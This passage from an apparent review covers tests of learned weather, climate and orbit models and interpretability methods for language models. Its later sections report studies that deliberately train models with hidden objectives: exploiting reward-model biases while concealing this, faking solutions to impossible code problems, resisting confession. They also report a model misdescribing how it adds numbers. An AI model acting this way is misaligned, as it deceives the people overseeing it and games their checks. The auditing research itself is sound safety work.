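Larger models can also fail to conserve energy. ACE2-SOM, a learned atmosphere joined to a simple ocean, clearly did so in a run with abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model adds the same amount to the air temperature everywhere after each time step, so that the planet's energy balances. With this correction, however, an error over one ocean slightly changes the temperature over every continent.

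### Disturbing a weather model

Checking conservation laws can show whether a model's totals add up, but not whether its storms grow as they should. Scientists can test storm growth by disturbing the model and watching what happens. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) does this with Pangu-Weather, a network trained to forecast using 1979 to 2017 data from ERA5, a European reanalysis.

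They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the model would change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

next state = model's forecast from the current state − drift of the average state + any added heating

The simulated atmosphere now stays still unless the researchers disturb it, so any movement is a response to the disturbance. The effects of a local disturbance spread outward at plausible speeds. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevents that.

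The hardest of their four experiments tested the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects the wind so that it mostly blows around areas of low pressure, not into them. Hakim and Masanam took a pressure surface about 5.5 kilometres up and lowered it by 100 metres, without adding the winds that normally accompany such a dip. After one hour, air was flowing towards the dip at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the flow had doubled in speed and turned clockwise. After six, it ran almost parallel to the contours of the dip, which was now 58 metres deep. The wind turned at about the right rate for that latitude, where a Foucault pendulum needs about nine hours for a quarter turn. Near the equator, where rotation has less effect on the wind, the modelled wind turned more slowly.

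In another experiment, the researchers placed areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals didn't intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour and ran the model again, a disturbance that had previously grown into a hurricane died away. Real hurricanes draw their energy from the condensation of water vapour, a process Pangu-Weather doesn't calculate explicitly. The model also produced realistic winter storms, and it responded to steady heating in the tropics with waves that reached both hemispheres.

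These results are impressive because the network had never seen such states and could hardly have produced them by replaying the most similar day in the record. But Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative, and they compared the responses with published theory and experiments, not with a conventional model given the same disturbances. Pangu-Weather also showed signs of not following one set of rules. It consists of four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the rate of change jumped whenever the simulation switched between them.

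A model that responds properly to a large disturbance can still respond badly to a tiny one. In the real atmosphere, small differences grow until two forecasts have little in common, which is called the butterfly effect. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, report that this growth can be weak or absent in networks trained on reanalyses, and that learned weather models can do worse than conventional ones on record-breaking extremes.

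A clearer physical failure comes from atmospheric chemistry. Aurora is a large network that Microsoft trained on weather and other atmospheric data and then adapted to forecast air pollution. It predicts individual pollutants well up to five days ahead. But Kelp and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hu and others, including Kelp, which found that Aurora's forecasts don't preserve the relationship between ozone and nitrogen oxides. In daylight, sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, which leads to new ozone, while nitric oxide destroys ozone and turns back into nitrogen dioxide. The amounts therefore stay close to a balance:

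rate at which sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide ≈ constant × nitric oxide × ozone ÷ nitrogen dioxide

Forecasts of individual gases can be good even when their combination is wrong. If nitric oxide and ozone are each 10% too high and nitrogen dioxide is 10% too low, the implied rate is 1.1 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9, or 34% too high. These percentages are only an illustration, but Aurora made worse errors in some places, where it predicted negative concentrations. It was not explicitly trained on the relationship between the three gases, though its inputs contained the information needed to learn it.

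### Eight learned models and a warmer ocean

Scientists need to run many models through the same experiment to find out whether such strengths and weaknesses are common. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) applied the design of AMIP, the 1989 comparison of atmosphere models, to eight learned models from six groups.

Each team could train its model only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The model then ran five simulations of the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The last ten years were the out-of-sample test. One team broke the training rule slightly, because its model, DLESyM, had trained on data up to June 2016.

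The organizers also forbade carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises so steadily that a network can use it as a clock and learn, for example, when the major El Niños happened. The ban is a sensible precaution against memorization, but it leaves the sea surface as the models' only source of information about global warming.

The learned models did well on ordinary scores. Most had smaller average errors than CM4, a conventional model from GFDL, for variables both near the ground and higher up. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. Most made the weather vary too little from day to day, typically by 2 to 10%, whereas CM4 often made it vary too much. But the comparison favours the learned models, because they were trained on the same reanalysis used to score them. CM4's run also stopped in 2014, so Henn and colleagues couldn't compare it with the learned models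 on the unseen decade.

The models differed much more when they had to simulate warming. Henn and colleagues asked for extra runs with the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. No observations exist for these conditions, but physical theory and conventional models both indicate that land should warm more than the sea, partly because dry ground can't lose as much heat through evaporation.

| Model | How it produces weather | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
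|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Steps forward six hours at a time | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | Draws separate snapshots to fit the sea temperatures | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Steps forward a month at a time | Too weak | Cools |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Step forward using daily averages | Fairly accurate | Warms, but without the extra warming expected over land |
| DLESyM | Steps forward six hours at a time | Fairly accurate | Warms more than the sea |
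| NeuralGCM-HRD | Combines equations for air motion with learned formulas | Fairly accurate | Warms more than the sea |

The eighth model, NeuralGCM, shares its underlying simulation with NeuralGCM-HRD, so the two are not independent. Agreement on rainfall was somewhat better. Most models that predict rain put more of it in the tropical rain belts, as CM4 does.

The three models that cooled the land are the same three that warmed too little between 2015 and 2024. Testing on this unseen decade therefore gave a useful warning that the average errors did not. Even cBottle's map of warming over the training years looked good. But the two ArchesWeather models passed the test of the recent decade and still missed the contrast between land and sea, so testing on unseen years doesn't reveal every failure. These results support ClimateBench's choice to combine scores on recent years with physical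 checks, including a check of the land-sea contrast.

#### Why did the land cool?

Nobody knows yet why land failed to warm in some models when the sea surface was warmed. Henn and colleagues considered whether the cause was how each team filled in sea surface temperature over land, where it has no value. Some teams used a constant and left it unchanged in the warmed runs, which might have led their networks to treat the land as still cool. This explanation fits cBottle and MD-1.5, but not the ArchesWeather models, which also used a constant and whose land warmed, or ACE2.1, which didn't use one and whose land cooled. DLESyM's team filled the gaps with values from the nearby ocean and warmed those too, so part of the model's good result may come from how the input was handled.

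Scientists traced the fault in CESM2 by swapping its cloud formulas one at a time. ACE2.1 has no land formula to swap, so the intercomparison revealed the failure but not which part of the model caused it.

ACE2.1 warms only weakly, whereas an earlier version that received carbon dioxide as an input matched the observed trend. Henn and colleagues think that removing this input probably explains the difference, because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the record. Carbon dioxide does warm the land directly, so the earlier version may have learned some real physics. It may equally have learned that a higher carbon dioxide value means a later and warmer year, which would produce the same trend.

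Separating the effects of carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature requires experiments that change each while holding the other fixed. In their review, Beucler and Neelin set a minimum requirement for AI in climate modelling that causes such as greenhouse gases be explicit enough in a model for scientists to vary them independently. AIMIP's first phase couldn't include such an experiment because it banned carbon dioxide as an input, though Henn and colleagues hope to relax the ban later.

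#### Using the conventional models' own software

In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) evaluated ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM with software that PCMDI developed for conventional models. The software calculates hundreds of statistics, including process diagnostics. They gave the learned models the same sea surface temperatures as the CMIP6 models and called the results encouraging. But this version of ACE2 was trained on data from 1940 to 2020, so its training data covered most of the historical period.

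Some models could not reliably complete their runs. The original NeuralGCM needed a correction that holds the average surface pressure steady. Of the two later versions, one produced three stable runs to the end of 2014, and the other, which simulates rain directly, produced none. Scoring only the completed runs can make an unstable model look better than it is.

Pallotta and colleagues also describe more specific tests by other groups. Baxter and others found in 2026 that ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduce the large waves in the tropical atmosphere but struggle with the timing of the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months. Waves from below drive that reversal, but realistic large waves alone are not enough for a model to get it right. Duan and others found in 2025 that NeuralGCM could reproduce the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific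 Northwest, but warned that it may underestimate future heatwaves because it has no land component. This is one of the few cases in which researchers can connect an expected error in a learned model to a particular missing part.

### Looking inside weather models

Researchers have only begun to examine the activations of weather models, mostly with methods first developed for language models. According to Kelp and colleagues, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of GraphCast, Google's learned weather model, into candidate features. Some became active where there were tropical cyclones, large areas of rain or atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air). Others corresponded to the model's grid or to geography.

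Kelp and colleagues cite the second group as evidence that a skilful model can rely on structure unrelated to physical processes. This seems a little harsh, because a conventional model also has to include the locations of mountains, and any model on a grid must keep track of its grid points. Such features would be worrying if GraphCast used location as a substitute for physics, for instance by predicting storms wherever storms had been common, but a list of features can't show whether it does.

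The cyclone features need the same caution, because a feature may become active during cyclones without affecting the forecast. To rule this out, researchers have to suppress the feature and see whether the predicted storm weakens. Kelp and colleagues want such tests to become routine. They argue that weather models need them more than language models do, because a weather model can't write out any reasoning. But a language model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its computation, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest. Weather models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can check a supposed cyclone feature against real cyclones.

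### Orbits without a law of gravity

Astronomy offers the cleanest test of whether a network has learned a law, because the law governing orbits can be written in one line. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted a planet's next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

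Two kinds of knowledge could produce such predictions. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

force ∝ mass of planet × mass of star ÷ distance²

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, which also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses.

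#### How the probe works

The probe is based on the idea that a network that has learned a law should use it when learning something new from a few examples. According to Newton, everything that matters about a planet at a given moment is its "state": the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe tests whether the network treats orbits with similar states alike.

1. The researchers invent a small task with 100 examples, in which the right answer depends only on the state.
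2. They train a copy of the network on it and record its answers for other orbits.
3. They repeat this with 100 different tasks, using a fresh copy each time.
4. They check whether orbits with similar states received similar answers, and compare the result with a simple model that received the true state directly.

The network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

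In a more direct experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to output the force on a planet. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on forces in thousands of solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × mass)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the program on the answers of a model given the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

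Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But a formula search returns a formula even when the numbers don't follow a simple one, so the five results are better evidence that the network has no law than that it has five.

They found something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The networks couldn't reliably reconstruct the board, but the wrong boards they produced often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. They had apparently learned as much about the board as their task required. Across several types of network, those that did better on the probe also learned new tasks about the board more easily.

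#### Does the probe show what the network uses?

The probe changes the network's weights before it measures anything, so it may show what the network can easily learn next rather than what it computes when it predicts an orbit. A network could calculate gravity in its middle layers in a form that a little extra training doesn't reveal.

This describes the method correctly. Vafa and colleagues say that they study how a model learns instead of what its fixed activations contain. They do so because researchers who look for a quantity in a network's activations can often find several that fit, and finding one doesn't prove that the network uses it. What a model can reuse also matters because people buy large general-purpose models to adapt them to new tasks.

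The result is still some evidence about the original network. If its activations already contained the force in a simple form, training it to output that force should have been easy, and the comparison model shows that the examples were sufficient for any model with access to the state. But the probe can't rule out a hidden calculation. It supports the claim that the network had no law of gravity ready for reuse. Testing the stronger claim that the network never used one requires examining its internals.

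In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the weights that Vafa's group had released and found a more basic problem. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, much like words, instead of as a number, so it had to learn from the data which symbols were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a position from the symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate representation of position, the network could hardly calculate the square of a distance. Liu and colleagues concede that the network might encode positions more accurately in a form their linear method would miss, but their finding agrees with the probe's and offers a reason for it.

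It also makes the original result less general, because the failure may be due more to cutting space into 7,000 symbols than to learning from prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on positions as ordinary numbers, added noise to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions each one received. They then looked in the activations for the force, which Newton's method needs, and the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler's method needs.

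| Past positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it. With only two positions it can't do that, and the force appears instead. This is evidence from inside the network, but it has a weakness. Over a short time step, the positions of a planet obey roughly this equation:

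next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet's acceleration, and so the force on it, can be calculated by simple arithmetic from its last two positions and its next one. A readout could therefore find much of the force in any network that predicts the next position well from the last two, even if the network has no separate step for calculating the force. To show that the network relies on the force, researchers would have to alter the force encoded inside it and check that the predicted path changes accordingly.

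The table also complicates the case for choosing models by their mechanisms. The network whose mechanism was closer to Newtonian mechanics made worse predictions, because a method that uses only two positions is more sensitive to noise. An ellipse is also a good description of a planet's orbit around a single star. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on motions unlike any in its training data, but they call this speculation and didn't test it.

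## Interventions inside language models

The orbit studies did not alter a quantity inside the network to see whether the prediction changed. Researchers do this routinely with language models, though they first have to work out where to intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tools for both steps. Some tools only read a network's activations, while others change them.

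### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a model registers that a sentence is in the past tense, they would record its activations on many past-tense and present-tense sentences and fit a formula:

score = weights × activations + constant

If the score separates the two kinds of sentence on new examples, the activations contain information about tense. But Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may not use what a probe finds, and that a probe may be detecting something else, such as how common a word is. The readout of force from the orbit networks was a probe of this kind.

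A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds the model's activations from a few of them at a time:

activations ≈ strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + …

training loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

The last term penalizes using many features at once, and a larger λ makes the penalty heavier. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "Texas". The label is a guess from those examples, and the feature may not activate everywhere the label suggests it should. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead.

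### Changing the activations

In an ablation, researchers replace the activations of one part of the network with zeros or averages and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they replace the activations with those the same part had on a different input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an experiment similar to patching on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It could have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin or worked out the state first. The researchers found a group of features for Texas, and a group for California in a similar question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model's answer to the Dallas question changed to Sacramento.

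This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how to measure such an effect. The score is how much more likely the model is to answer "Sacramento" than "Austin", so a negative score means that it answers "Austin".

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Dallas question | −4 |
| Oakland question | +6 |
| Dallas question, with the state features from the Oakland run | +3 |
| Dallas question, with some other features from the Oakland run | −3.5 |
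| Dallas question, with the state features set to their average | −1 |

The usual measure is how much of the difference between the two questions the patch reproduces:

recovery = (patched score − Dallas score) ÷ (Oakland score − Dallas score)

For the state features this is (3 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.7, and for the other features it is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05. The state features therefore account for most of the difference. Some of the rest may come from a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since Lindsey and colleagues found such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. In the last row, the model still outputs Austin after the ablation, but the score falls to a quarter of its original value, so checking only the answer would miss the effect.

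Patching most resembles the way Gleckler and colleagues replaced simulated cloud effects with observed ones, since both put different values into one step of a calculation. Zhu and colleagues made a broader change when they swapped CESM2's cloud formulas, because a new formula changes how the model responds to every state of the atmosphere. A patch changes one set of values on one input, so researchers have to repeat it on many inputs before they can generalize. The climate scientists also knew in advance where each formula began and ended, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had to assemble the Texas group by hand. They did so before measuring its effect, which makes it harder to fit the group to the result.

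Their method has larger gaps too. They found the features in a simplified copy of the model, and they report that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues add that when researchers ran such a copy entirely in place of another, fairly small model, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers therefore need to intervene on the original model, because the copy may contain steps that the original doesn't.

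### Right answers by unexpected routes

Researchers were concerned about how language models reach right answers before most of these tools existed. In 2018, two groups described the language-inference models that could answer from only one of the two sentences. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a pattern that works on the test but isn't the ability the test is meant to measure. Other researchers responded by writing harder examples, filtering out the easy ones and training models to ignore the pattern. Lee and colleagues note that all this work proceeded by trial and error with test questions. They suggest that with a reliable way to look inside the models, researchers could have found the shortcut and measured how much each model used it.

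A model can also reach a right answer by an unfamiliar but sound method. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another set handled only the last digits, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorized addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two sets gave 95.

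When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. The features active while it produced the 95 were the same as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, a separate process from learning to add. The description is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, even though both give the right answer.

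Estimating the size of a sum and working out its last digit is a valid way to add, so the model should not be marked down for not carrying the 1. But a poor estimate can make the answer wrong by exactly ten. An estimate of 92 gives the correct answer, 95, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 88 would give 85. Someone who knew only the model's own description of its method would have no reason to look for such errors.

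The researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that didn't ask for a sum, a citation of the journal *Polymer* in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is better evidence than the original sum, because the researchers had identified the feature on one kind of problem and correctly predicted its effect on another.

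In medicine, an evaluator has more existing knowledge to compare a model's mechanism with. Lindsey and colleagues described to a language model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. A doctor can judge whether preeclampsia was reasonable to suspect, much as a meteorologist can judge whether rain should depend on humidity. The researchers call this a proof of concept with textbook symptoms, and some of the model's other diagnoses were harder to follow.

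### Predicting errors on unfamiliar questions

These cases explain model answers that researchers had already seen. For evaluation, it matters more whether knowing a mechanism helps predict a model's answers to new questions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

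In one of their five tasks, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues used that intermediate result as follows:

1. They found where the activations hold it, using questions that the model answered correctly.
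2. They gave the model a new question and patched its intermediate result into runs on several of the old questions.
3. If the old answers changed as the mechanism implies, they predicted that the new answer was right.

Suppose the model's intermediate result for a new question is "second name". Patching this result into the model's processing of a sentence about Anna and Tom should make it answer "Tom". If it answers something else, the intermediate step probably failed on the new question, so the model's answer to that question is suspect.

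Huang and colleagues compared this with other methods, the simplest of which is to trust answers to which the model gives a high probability. They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter but lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives results for one change per task. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

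| Task | Change | Best score from output probabilities | Score from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | Names from another language | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Checking whether a price is within a range | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts | Another language | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.77 |

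Patching did best on eight of ten such changes. Its advantage was largest in the first two tasks, whose mechanisms researchers knew well. On exam questions in their familiar form, patching scored slightly worse than the output probabilities, 0.79 against 0.81. Those questions range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so there was hardly any common mechanism to check.

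This is the clearest evidence so far that examining a mechanism can reveal errors that aren't apparent from the output. But Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered accuracy, so ordinary testing had already shown the decline. Patching added information about which answers were wrong. That would be useful in a deployed system, where nobody has an answer key, though each check requires running the model many times.

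The study also found that a part of the model can strongly affect the output and still be poor at predicting errors. Huang and colleagues think this happens when the model computes an early step correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a climate model could have a realistic humidity field and still put the rain in the wrong place.

#### Sums in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tried a related idea on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model 2,000 sums and differences, first in digits and then in words.

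To find the circuit for digits, they compared problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 and estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference in the model's answers. They kept the top 1% of units, then did the same for the problems written in words. The overlap in the table is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
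|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The models did better in languages with more overlap. Models with more overlap in English also tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation for Italian was too weak to rule out chance. On single problems, when a model hardly used the circuit for digits, its answer was nearly always wrong, but when it did use the circuit, the answer could be right or wrong. Circuit use is therefore a better predictor of failure than of success. Process tests of climate models have a similar limitation, because simulating a process badly is a reason to distrust a model, but simulating it well doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

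De Varda and colleagues then compared the circuit with simpler predictors on Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit did at least as well as two probes trained on thousands of marked answers, although it needed none itself. But entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, did better. In Spanish, entropy accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness and the circuit for 5.3%. In English the two were nearly equal, at 11.9% and 11.0%. Entropy is calculated from the output alone and takes very little computation. The circuit added some information in all three languages, but entropy is the better choice if only one of the two can be used.

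Circuits may also vary within a single task for harmless reasons. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on several variants of the same task. The circuit found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs of variants tested. If a model uses a second sound method for a reworded question, an evaluator who looks only for the first method will raise a false alarm.

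The highest correlation comes from image models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would do on pictures in an unfamiliar style. For each class of object, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit the model used in different styles of picture, then calculated:

alignment = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

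A model scores well if it uses much the same circuit to recognize dogs in every style and doesn't use that circuit for horses. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' accuracy on the new style, while the best method that compared activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their estimates settle on a stable ranking as they sample more styles, but they assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy and support that assumption only with experiments. The 48 models also came from four very different designs, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between strong and weak designs. There is little reason to expect the same correlation for language models, because their tasks rarely divide into neat classes.

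### Where the tools are unreliable

Huang's and de Varda's groups each knew what they were looking for, but the tools are much less dependable when researchers use them to explore a model.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Rare features tend not to reappear, unlike common, clear ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which is often about rare behaviour. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features may never become active.

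The data used to find a feature also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Kissane and others studied the feature behind a chatbot's refusals. The feature they found in chat conversations didn't carry over when the same model read ordinary web text, so an evaluator who relied on it to detect refusals would have been misled when the format changed. Evaluators hope that looking inside models will solve the problem of failure on unfamiliar data, but here the method of looking inside has the same problem.

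A simple probe is often a better choice than an autoencoder when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. For example, a probe for words beginning with S would respond to "short", while the autoencoder's feature may not. Lee and colleagues cite tests in which autoencoders helped when data were scarce or corrupted but often gave no benefit on unfamiliar data. Autoencoders can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, but researchers then need another method to confirm them.

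Steering means adding a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more honest. Because steering is an intervention, it may give stronger evidence than a probe does, but that evidence has limits. Lee and colleagues report that its effect varies widely between inputs, and that on some it does nothing or has side effects. Even when steering works, it shows only that the pattern can change the behaviour, not that the model normally uses it.

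Different methods can also give different accounts of the same activations. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to a middle layer, to show which output the model is leaning towards at that point. The tuned lens is first trained to translate the middle layers into the format of the last one. This makes the readings cleaner, but they also tend to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer. A researcher looking for the step from Dallas to Texas might therefore see it with the logit lens and miss it with the tuned lens.

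For some newer tools, researchers train a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, such as what persona that model has adopted. Barez and colleagues warn of a severe and common failure in which the explaining model infers the original prompt and guesses the answer from that. Its explanation can then be correct without describing the activations.

### Looking for behaviour that someone planted

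Nobody can be certain that a tool has found everything in an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. This resembles the perfect-model test in ClimateBench, where scientists also know the right answer because they created the simulated world.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organized such an exercise at Anthropic. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers and has biases. The researchers taught a language model about a list of these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others on the list that the training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

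Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it is often taken to be. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so we can't tell which kind of access made the difference. The experiment also included only four teams and one model.

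#### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which was more effective than the other.

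The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It always had ordinary chat access and received one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
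| Assisted user sampling | A helper gets the target to write what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | A helper writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's output. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model. As a group, the tools that used internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the models that had the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Honesty steering was harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

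Autoencoders did make a clear difference in one case. With chat access alone, the agent found that a model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16. But it found the behaviour more often, in 15 of 16 runs, with each of two of the assisted output tools. Assisted user sampling did about as well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, with 15 of 16 runs successful on one version and 14 of 16 on another, while no internal tool helped.

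The investigator agent was part of the problem. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed a good clue in the form of features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the support provided with a tool, such as a second model that writes the prompts, matters as much as the tool itself, though perhaps less for more capable agents. Stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are already available, but they might also get more out of the output tools, so the ranking may not change.

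Given these results, a feature or probe is a reasonable source of hypotheses, and an intervention with the predicted effect on new inputs is good evidence for a specific claim. A search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model is safe, because even the best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, with ten guesses per run.

The best evidence that internal access helps comes from comparing two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Minder and others gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Developers usually have both versions, so they could run this check. It may work less well on accidental faults, because training on a single subject leaves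 unusually clear traces, and a fault that develops gradually over a model's whole training may not.

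## Predicting AI behaviour from patterns across many models

People who can't examine a model's activations can still compare the model with others. If researchers have scored many earlier models on two tasks and the scores lie close to a line, they can use a new model's score on the first task to forecast its score on the second. This is the same calculation as an emergent constraint, with AI models in place of climate models. AI researchers have the advantage that they can often check the forecast soon afterwards by running the second task.

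### Accuracy on the line

The best-known example comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, ranging from modern neural networks to much older methods. They then measured each model's accuracy on new pictures of the same kind as its training pictures, and on pictures that differed in some way, such as satellite images taken several years later.

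Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which bends any straight line near the top. They therefore converted each accuracy with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. On this scale the models lay close to a line:

probit(accuracy on changed pictures) ≈ a + b × probit(accuracy on familiar pictures)

With invented values of −0.4 for a and 0.9 for b, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar pictures would get about 77% on the changed ones, and a model with 95% would get about 86%.

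The fit was often extremely close. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and tested on a careful imitation of it, R² was 0.997. For the satellite images it was 0.984, higher than the snow constraint's 0.92. Training a model for longer or on more pictures moved it along the line but not away from it.

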